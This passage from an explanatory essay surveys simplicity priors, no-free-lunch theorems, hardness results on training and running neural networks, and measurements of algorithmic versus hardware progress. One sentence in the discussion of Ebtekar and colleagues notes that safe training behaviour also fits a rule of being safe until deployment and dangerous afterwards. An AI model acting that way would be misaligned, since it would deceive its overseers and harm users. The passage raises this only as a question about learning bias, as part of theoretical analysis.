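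Later work has looked for the source of the bias. In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which yes-or-no rule each network computed. A rule's frequency fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, however the researchers chose the random parameters. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that in wide networks, which have many units in each layer, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings compute rules that a much narrower network could also compute. The proof fits experiments in which researchers drew random networks until one matched the training data and found that it generalised well. The bias therefore cannot come only from the usual training procedure. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that the bias extends to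 all short programs.

### Free lunches under a simplicity prior

In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter formalised the reply. They replaced equal probabilities with a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that favours labellings that short programs can generate, as Solomonoff induction does. Under this prior there is a free lunch for learning, because one learner can do well on every problem with enough structure.

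After a million 1s, for example, a program that prints 1s so far and 0s afterwards needs about 20 extra bits to specify where the change happens. That program therefore has about a millionth of the weight of one that prints 1 forever, so the learner guesses 1. As with Solomonoff induction, if a k-bit program produces all the labels, the learner makes at most k errors, however many inputs there are.

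The same bias helps much less with black-box optimisation. Tom Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2014 that under a simplicity prior, search methods no longer perform equally well on average, but the best method has only a small advantage. The difficulty can be seen with a function on a billion points that is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. A program for it needs a fixed amount of code plus about 30 bits for the position of the 1. There are a billion such functions, each with a weight of at least a fixed multiple of one billionth, so together they hold at least a fixed share of the total probability, however large the space is.

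When a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, evaluating other points reveals almost nothing about where the 1 is. If one function in a thousand is of this kind, these functions alone raise the average search to about 500,000 evaluations, and this number grows in proportion to the number of points. A learner that always answers 0 predicts such a function almost perfectly, since it is wrong at only one point in a billion, but an optimiser has to find that point.

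### Why past success cannot justify the bias

The past success of simple rules does not by itself justify a simplicity prior, because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to whole problems, as the example of the 100 lamps showed. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this generally in a meta-level theorem. Take N problems, each of them a rule that gives one of k labels to each of n inputs, and suppose a learner has seen the complete rules for the first m. Then kⁿ⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ sequences of rules remain possible, and each of the kⁿ candidates for the next rule occurs in exactly kⁿ⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ of them. The proof numbers the kⁿ rules and treats each number as a label. Studying how well past problems had predicted later ones would not help the learner, because the same counting applies at that level.

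The compression figures for reviews, speech and images therefore don't justify expecting the next dataset to compress, unless we already assume that new datasets resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings of Goldblum and colleagues but ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why"?

The first half of their question concerns the language used to measure complexity. In the earlier example with 19 numbers, most people would guess that the rule returns its input, which is easy to write in any ordinary programming language. But someone could design a language with a one-letter command for the contrived cubic rule and no short way to return the input, which would make the cubic the simpler rule. Every set of starting probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because a language can always give likely rules short names and unlikely rules long ones.

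### A bias towards accessible methods

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by asking which methods a forecaster could use, instead of assuming that the world is simple. They call a method accessible if short instructions lead to it from information the forecaster already has. For example, writing out *Hamlet* takes the whole play, but a computer with internet access needs only a one-line address to find a copy. A method that contains next year's sports results is inaccessible today. A library of every possible 410-page book wouldn't make it accessible, because directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book.

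Their ideal predictor, M, is a version of Solomonoff induction in which every program can read q, a record of all the information available to the forecaster. This record includes known programming languages, datasets and trained models, so the choice of a starting language matters little. Their Theorem 3 compares M with any rival predictor R that has code p. A predictor's loss L on the data x is the sum of log₂(1/probability) over the symbols that actually occur. The theorem states that

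L(M) − L(R) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where I(p : x) is the number of bits by which M's loss would fall if it could read p as well as q, and c depends only on the reference computer.

The proof is that if M could read p, one of the programs in its mixture would run R, so M would do about as well as R or better. R's lead over M therefore can't be much larger than the improvement M would get from reading p, which is I(p : x) by definition.

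For example, let x be the results of 1,000 future coin flips. M loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code contains the results loses nothing, but that code holds 1,000 bits of information about x. Another rival's code might contain a million random bits unrelated to the flips. Those bits provide no information about x, so this rival has no significant lead over M. An older bound, which depends on the complexity of the rival's whole code, would only limit its lead to about a million bits.

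Theorem 5 limits the chance of inventing a rival predictor that happens to contain the right information. If a short program writes predictors, even with the help of random numbers, they contain on average at most about as many bits of information about x as the program itself. A predictor can contain more by luck, but the chance of this roughly halves with each extra bit. If physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, this limit also applies to engineers who design predictors from the information they have.

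Theorem 3 does not guarantee that M will predict well. If the world were pure noise, M would lose about one bit per symbol, and every accessible rival would do about as badly. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer this kind of guarantee because people can know more about the methods available to them than about how the world will behave.

The theorem also covers only predictors that state probabilities, and it fails if the score simply counts right and wrong guesses. In that case, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M is wrong every time, while at least one of two constant predictors, always 0 or always 1, is right at least half the time. M also has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A computable approximation that runs all programs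 in parallel has the same exponential slowdown as Levin's search. If computation were unlimited, only new information could improve much on M, but real developers pay for computation, so they can still gain a great deal from better algorithms.

Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate M. They cite the work on random networks and arguments that language models learn from examples in a prompt much as Solomonoff induction would. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs, with no real data, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that the training data alone can't explain this success, so Ebtekar and colleagues want to know what bias such networks have before training. The evidence so far shows a resemblance, but nobody has measured how close it is.

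The comparison with M could in principle show whether a fault lies in the algorithm or the data. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If M would avoid this mistake with the same pictures, a better general algorithm might avoid it too. If not, developers need to supply more information. Safety training has a similar ambiguity. Answers that are safe during training fit both the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe until deployment and dangerous afterwards", and the system's bias determines which one it learns.

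### Simplicity or a chosen model

Sterkenburg, writing six months before Ebtekar and colleagues, doubted that simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction works. The method's guarantee depends on giving every computable rule some weight above zero, whether or not that weight depends on the rule's length. Sterkenburg also pointed out that the same class of universal predictors can be defined without giving short programs a special role.

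He is equally sceptical of the usual assurance that changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The constant matters less as a sequence grows if the two languages are fixed, but for any given sequence, one can choose two languages that make its complexity differ by any amount.

Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer this by including all known languages in q. He objects to the advice to approximate an ideal predictor because the theory doesn't show which approximation works best in limited time, and that objection still applies to their predictor. He sees findings like Mingard's as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit a network's bias.

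In 2021 Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald proposed a more modest justification. In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learning algorithm receives only data, so its bias must be part of the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms also take a model, such as a set of candidate rules, which the user chooses for each application. The algorithm then has a justification relative to that model.

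Suppose the model contains 1,000 rules, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 random examples. There is at least a 99 per cent chance that the chosen rule's error rate on new data from the same source is within five percentage points of the best rule's. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. One algorithm can therefore be better than another even though neither can guarantee that the model contains a good rule.

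This account suits a statistician who knows the subject and can defend a choice of model. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, because nobody chooses a separate model for each question. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that the assumptions become harder to defend as the range of problems widens.

### The dispute over general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that all intelligence is specialised for some range of problems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks that human intelligence is specialised and objects to calling it general. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which proposes a different goal for AI. The goal is to build systems that can learn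 to exceed humans at anything important humans do and can also fill gaps where humans lack ability.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he maintained that brains and large AI models are still general, because in principle they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports that in February 2026 he defined a general AI as one with all the cognitive capabilities of humans.

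The theorems support Chollet and LeCun if "general" means able to learn every conceivable rule. There are about 10³⁰ possible pictures made of 100 black or white pixels, so there are about 2 to the power 10³⁰ ways to sort them into two groups. A machine with 10¹⁸ bits of memory can represent at most 2 to the power 10¹⁸ of these ways, a tiny fraction. Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable is also too strong if it means eventually predicting every computable sequence, since Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some of these sequences. A general-purpose computer can run any program someone gives it, but finding the program from data is a different task.

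None of this shows that chemistry, law and chess need separate learners. Nearly all the rules that a general learner must give up look like noise, and a single bias towards simple or accessible rules might work for all three subjects. The image networks that learned from tables are modest evidence for this. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that networks with little built-in knowledge replaced hand-designed methods for recognising images, and that designs with still weaker assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. But they acknowledge that a universal learner can do much worse than a specialised one that uses background information, unless the universal learner has access to the same information. The case for specialised systems therefore depends on the available data and computation, which the theorems do not specify.

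LeCun has also suggested that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. A system could do this without having practised the task, but the no-free-lunch theorems imply that it would still need a bias. Humans have such a bias from evolution and experience, which may help explain why they need far less data than current AI systems.

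## Hardness results about training and running neural networks

A learner with a suitable bias still has to find parameters that fit its data, and the trained network then has to produce its answers with limited computation. Theorists have proved hardness results about both tasks. Some critics of AI conclude from these results that nobody can create a human-like system by training, or that language models will always fail at complicated work.

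### Training a network with three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training can be NP-hard even for a neural network with three nodes. Each node is a threshold unit, which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two nodes read the n inputs, and the third combines their outputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network give the right output on every training example.

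Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, dividing people into two teams so that no committee on a given list falls entirely within one team. Each person becomes one input of the network. The training examples require it to output 1 when all inputs are off, 0 when only one person's input is on, and 1 when the inputs of all of a committee's members, and no others, are on. Suppose, for simplicity, that the last node outputs 1 only if both of the others do. For each person, at least one of those two nodes must output 0 when only that person's input is on, and the person joins that node's team.

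If a node outputs 1 when every input is off and 0 when only Ann's is on, Ann's weight in that node must be negative and large enough to pull the total down to the threshold or below. If a whole committee were on one team, all its members would have such weights in the same node. With all their inputs on, the total would be at least as low, so the network would output 0 where the example requires 1. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid division into teams, and any valid division gives suitable weights.

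The theorem applies to a learner that must use exactly three nodes. If the network can have one hidden unit per training example, it can memorise any consistent set of examples, and suitable weights are easy to calculate. Memorising doesn't help with new cases, but a smaller enlargement can also make training easy. If the two hidden nodes have thresholds of zero, and the last node computes whether their outputs differ, the outputs differ when the product of the hidden nodes' weighted sums is negative. That product is itself a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a single unit that takes all the pairwise products as inputs can compute the same function. For 100 inputs there are 5,050 such products, and linear programming finds the weights of a single unit in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a more powerful representation can make a hard training problem easy.

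Training a small network can be hard even if it is allowed to make errors. Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket proved this in 2008 for examples that two threshold units could classify perfectly. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find a combination of any fixed number of such units that classifies the examples noticeably better than a coin flip. Avoiding this limit requires letting the number of units grow with the problem, but even that does not help with learning rules built to hide a cipher's key.

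Modern networks have far more parameters than a compact solution would need. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image networks could fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly with the usual training method, so exact fitting was evidently not the obstacle for networks of that size.

### Parity and the limits of gradients

The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. It does poorly on the parity problem, where the input is n bits and the label indicates whether a secret set of k of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible secret sets.

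The right algorithm solves this problem easily. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the set, so slightly more than 100 examples are almost always enough to identify the set. Gaussian elimination can then solve the equations in about a million steps.

Gradient descent has trouble because the error doesn't fall until the learner has found the whole secret set. If the set is bits 2, 5 and 9, a learner that uses only bits 2 and 5 still gets half the labels wrong, because bit 9 is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

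Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from 1993, formalizes the difficulty. The learner can only ask for averages over the data, such as how often the label agrees with some formula, and it receives each answer to within a tolerance τ. A gradient is a list of such averages, one for each weight.

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parity rules therefore add up to at most 1. This means that at most 1/τ² rules can shift the answer by more than τ, and an uninformative answer eliminates only those rules. With a tolerance τ of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 17 trillion sets, so in the worst case the learner needs about 17 million queries. For a fixed k, the number of sets and the number of queries both grow as nᵏ. Training a network with more weights provides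 more averages per step, but each step also takes more computation.

Ordinary networks seem to come fairly close to this bound. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several types of network on parity problems. The networks learned the rule in a number of steps that grew roughly as nᵏ, and their accuracy typically stayed near 50 per cent for a long time before it jumped. The bound assumes that the averages are imprecise, so it does not cover every form of gradient descent. In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed that gradient descent with very small batches of examples and very precise numbers can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, if the network is designed for the purpose.

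A more practical way around the barrier is to include intermediate results in the training data. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that this makes parity learnable by gradient descent in polynomial time. Suppose each example also gives the parity of the first two secret bits, then the parity of the first three, and so on. The first result depends on only two input bits, and each later result depends on only one input bit and the previous result. For 10 secret bits, there are nine results and about 48,000 pairs to consider in total, instead of 17 trillion sets of 10 bits.

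In the parity problem, those intermediate results have to come from someone who already knows the secret set. People have written many worked solutions to other problems, and language models train on them.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Blum and Rivest's theorem and the parity bound concern particular networks and rules. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue far more broadly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable for every method, including those not yet invented. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

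They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a human might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that humans might show in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

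Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human. Ingenia's program has to beat this chance by ε(n), and she has to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For n = 1,000, it could be enough to beat chance by 0.1 percentage points in one attempt out of a thousand. The samples contain no errors, and Ingenia may assume that a suitable program exists.

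The Ingenia theorem states that this problem is intractable even so. Its proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a yes-or-no label, and one of two statements is true:

- Some fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, does better than a coin flip by more than a negligible amount.

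A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that determining which statement is true is NP-hard, even though the two cases are almost as far apart as possible.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. One could give it the labelled strings as situations and behaviours, with K set to k, and test the resulting program on new strings. Ten million tests would measure the program's accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, enough to detect an edge of 0.1 points over chance. Because the method may fail most of the time, one would repeat the procedure many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the best one found will almost certainly beat chance, whereas if none exists, no program of the permitted length can. The method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and nearly all theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

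Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems must deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, because developers can run only tractable procedures. They take apparent likeness as a sign of weak testing. They also reject the idea of learning one human capacity at a time, arguing that if developers could learn all the parts and put them together quickly, they would have a fast way to learn the whole.

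### Which data the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof never uses a fact about human beings. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, would turn it into a proof that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. The same steps would also show that learning to tell whether a picture is darker than medium grey is intractable, although this is trivial to learn.

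The cause is that D changes meaning. In the problem description, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A learning method might work on human data but fail on Hirahara's strings. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem is sound but shows only that some easily computed rules are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete.

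To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that the hard cases occur in it. Van Rooij and colleagues don't define human behaviour or "human-like" in a way that would allow this. The condition that a fast program can produce the samples is too weak, because it also admits distributions in which people mostly utter gibberish. Real behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess.

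The argument might be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers whose output nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down, as it does for parity, and may be impossible but of little interest if the data leave it out. For example, no human could predict the messages of a person who encrypts with a secret list of random digits, so an AI could match human abilities without predicting them either.

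For the same reason, the theorem does not establish the claimed lower bound on the difficulty of building real systems. The engineer's task is easier than a real developer's because she gets perfect data and a very low pass mark, but it is also harder because her method has to work on every distribution.

The proof also depends on the limit on program length. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of at most k bits beats chance, but a longer one might. If the learning method could return longer programs, its success would no longer show which case holds. As with Blum and Rivest's three nodes, the proof as it stands covers only a learner restricted to a fixed size. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret K as the engineer's available memory and note that she can buy more, but they don't show that a given set of human data would remain hard to learn if she did.

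According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, van Rooij and colleagues presented a more guarded version of the claim at a workshop, stating that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A well-chosen class of networks might therefore still succeed. Guerzhoy likewise argues that any repaired proof would have to address inductive bias, since a network may suit human data even if a blind search would be hopeless.

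Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) returns to the dispute and mentions no reply from van Rooij and colleagues. The objection seems decisive against the claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable. It does not show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

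The later paper also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human intelligence, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument counts against the broad claim, which van Rooij and colleagues do make, that creating human-level minds is intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from samples, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour. A single success at one problem size also does not show how fast the required resources grow with problem size.

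### One pass of a transformer

Guerzhoy distinguishes whether a network can learn a skill from whether any setting of its parameters could produce that skill. For example, old language models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, whatever data they train on, because some of the digits they need are too far back to be included. A transformer can use its whole input, but its parameters are subject to a different restriction.

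A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers. At each position in the input, a layer combines information from other positions and then does a small calculation. This happens at all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the input.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that anything a transformer computes in one pass lies within a class called TC⁰, assuming that the number of digits in the network's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can each check whether most of their inputs are on.

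Many theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some simple problems. Suppose a player is given N instructions for rearranging five cups in a row. A child can find the final order by following the instructions one at a time. But David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as evaluating an arbitrary logical formula, which TC⁰ circuits probably cannot do. If they can't, no transformer can find the final order in a single pass for lists of every length.

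The restriction is weaker at realistic lengths than it sounds. Two consecutive rearrangements combine into one, so a network could combine the instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take 10 such rounds and a million take 20. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve problems of this kind if their depth grows as the logarithm of the input length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for any list of instructions people are likely to give it, although training might not find the right parameters.

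Intermediate steps change the theory much more. A language model runs one pass for each token it writes, and each pass can read all the earlier tokens. In the cups example, the model can write down the order after every instruction, so each pass applies only one rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a slightly modified transformer can solve every problem solvable by a machine with a fixed amount of memory if the number of steps is proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Intermediate steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically with the input length.

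In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer retrieves the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape from the last token that recorded a change there. The result shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them.

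### Tasks that need more operations than a pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, count all operations instead of consecutive steps. They estimate that a transformer needs about N² · d operations to process a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. The number of operations does not depend on the prompt's content. For example, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

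They infer that a language model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. Their theorem states that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, without doing the computation. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result showing that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less.

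The inference is correct for a single pass, but models write their answers over many passes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. The list grows exponentially with k, but so does the number of passes, because the model runs one for each token it writes. At the rate they measured, Llama performs more than six billion operations per token, far more than it takes to work out the next entry in a list. They treat finding the number of such strings as equally hard, although the answer is nᵏ.

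Another example is the schoolbook multiplication of two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps. A prompt that writes out both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million. The multiplication takes only about a million steps, which is within the bound that was supposed to exclude it.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that AI agents cannot in general check one another's work, because checking is often as hard as the task. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to test whether two n × n matrices A and B have the product C. The test multiplies both sides of the equation AB = C by the same random list of numbers and compares the results. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong product passes with a probability of at most one half. Twenty tests reduce that probability to less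 than one in a million. For n = 1,000, twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

Their main example of checking is a travelling-salesman tour of 20 cities. Without bounds or other shortcuts, a program would have to compare some 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that the tour is the shortest, but programs do use shortcuts. The classic exact algorithm takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps, which is 420 million for 20 cities. Llama performs about 260 times as many operations on those 17 tokens, but it couldn't check the tour in one pass because it cannot rearrange its operations into that algorithm. For large maps, proving that a tour is the shortest can be out of reach for every computer program, not just Llama.

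### Longer reasoning and tools

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this overcomes the limit, because each pass still performs only a bounded amount of computation and the number of tokens a model may write is too small for many tasks.

Their first reason is weak. An ordinary processor also does a small, bounded amount of work in each cycle, but it can run long computations by going through many cycles and storing intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can do the same with the tokens it writes.

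The limited number of tokens is a real obstacle. Sikka and Sikka cite a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575, more than most models could write out in one answer. But the models already failed at around ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves. At that size, unreliability is a more likely cause than the token limit. A model that has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right completes 1,023 moves without an error only about 36 per cent of the time.

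Sikka and Sikka concede that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Much of how people now use AI involves such systems. A model with access to a computer can write a short program that prints the correct moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with any number of disks. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without such a program. They had several separate language model calls vote on each of the 1,048,575 moves, and the solution contained no errors.

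## How much progress has come from computation and how much from better algorithms

One can solve the Hanoi puzzle with extra computation, by having models vote on every move, or with a better method, by writing a short program. People who regard complexity as a limit on AI expect most future gains to come from extra computation. Researchers have measured how much computation and better methods each contributed to past progress on search problems and language models.

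One way to separate the effects of computation and better algorithms is to fix a result, such as a test score, and track how much compute people need to reach it. If an old method needs compute C and a new one needs only C/f, the new method is worth an f-fold increase in compute. Another way is to run old software on new machines and new software on old machines, and compare the results.

### Swapping solvers and machines

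Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, made this swap for satisfiability. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas at least one solver in the group finished.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
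|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

By this count, two decades of better hardware and two decades of better software each added 37 solved formulas. Averaged across solvers, software helped slightly more, since a new solver on the old machine solved about 94 formulas and an old solver on the new machine about 80.

Together, however, hardware and software added 111 formulas, far more than the sum of their separate gains of 37 each. The new solvers solved 37 more formulas than the old ones on the 1999 machine and 74 more on the 2019 machine. There is no single correct way to divide the 111 between hardware and software, because each made the other more useful.

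The result also depends on the choice of formulas. Fichte and colleagues looked for a collection that was not too easy for modern solvers or too hard for old ones. A harder collection would probably have favoured the new software, since the new solvers on the new machine had solved almost all the formulas.

The experiment included several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. Among these, a faster machine helped only when the method had made the search small enough. His plain backtracking solver finished 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware improvements. His conflict-driven solver went from 31 to 98. When another program simplified each formula beforehand, the backtracking solver finished 4 on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

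### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming is the problem of choosing numbers, such as how much of each fuel a power company should buy, to minimise a cost while meeting linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for this. Integer programming also requires some of the numbers to be whole, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problem NP-hard.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new software was on average about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs. They also ran old code on an old and a new PC, and the new PC was about 20 times faster. Together, better software and hardware therefore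 gave a speed-up of about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs.

The speedup varied widely between problems. One integer program took 54 seconds on the old system and 1.6 seconds on the new one, a speedup that the hardware alone could explain. Another went from 32 hours to less than three seconds. The old solver split it into about 28,000 cases, while the new one solved it without splitting it.

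These averages leave out the largest gain. Of 240 integer programs in a standard collection, 149 remained unsolved by every old solver after 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The best new solver typically solved these in less than two minutes. Koch and colleagues decline to convert this into a speed-up, because the result would depend on the time limit set for the old solvers. If they counted each failure as a finish at the time limit, the speed-up would be a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

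For linear programs, by contrast, the old solvers could solve every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. This difference fits the theory, since extra computation helps little in an exponential search. Only 14 test problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so allowing twelve times as much computation solved few more. Koch and colleagues expect more and faster processor cores to do little to widen the range of solvable problems.

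Older studies report much larger software gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 integer programs on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a software speedup of 780,000 times from 1991 to 2015 and a hardware speedup of 570,000 times. By comparison, the 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues found amounts to only 22 per cent a year.

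Part of the gap comes from the dates. Earlier tests that Koch and colleagues review found that CPLEX, a leading solver, became about 12 times faster between 1997 and 2002, but only about 5 times faster over the following ten years. Their own average understates progress because it omits every problem that the old solvers never finished. However, developers tune new solvers on the public collections that researchers use to test them, which inflates the measured speedup. The hardware figures differ because Koch and colleagues compared single desktop processors, whereas a factor of 570,000 presumably describes the largest parallel machines.

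### Progress across algorithm families

Solvers for satisfiability and integer programming attract a lot of research, so they may have improved more than most software. Sherry and Thompson looked for the typical rate of improvement in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They collected 113 families of exact algorithms, grouped by the problem they solve, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the input.

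Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one. For the rest, how their gains compared with those from hardware depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that outpaced hardware |
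|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Better algorithms made searching a collection for the item most similar to a given one about 15 times faster with 100 items and about four million times faster with 100 million.

Some families showed no improvement because their early algorithms were already as good as any algorithm can be, and others may have received little attention. The study excludes heuristics and any improvement that doesn't change the worst case. Conflict-driven solvers still take exponential time on some formulas, so the study would not count the progress that Fichte and colleagues measured.

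Over two decades, better methods contributed at least as much as better hardware to the progress of practical search solvers, and they account for most of the integer programs that have become solvable. The claim that progress comes mainly from extra computation is therefore wrong for these solvers. It is closer to the truth for guaranteed worst-case performance, because where nobody has found a better exact algorithm, users who insist on a guarantee have had to rely on faster machines.

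### What a scaling law implies

For language models, researchers usually measure progress by how well a model predicts text, using its average loss per token, here in natural logarithms. When developers train models of one design with more and more compute C, the loss approximately follows a scaling law,

L(C) = E + a · C^(−α).

The constant E is the irreducible loss, which remains because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. A forecaster's Brier score has a similar floor. Only the second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows.

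Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an exponent α of 0.154 from the Chinchilla study, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022. With that exponent, each halving takes about 90 times as much compute.

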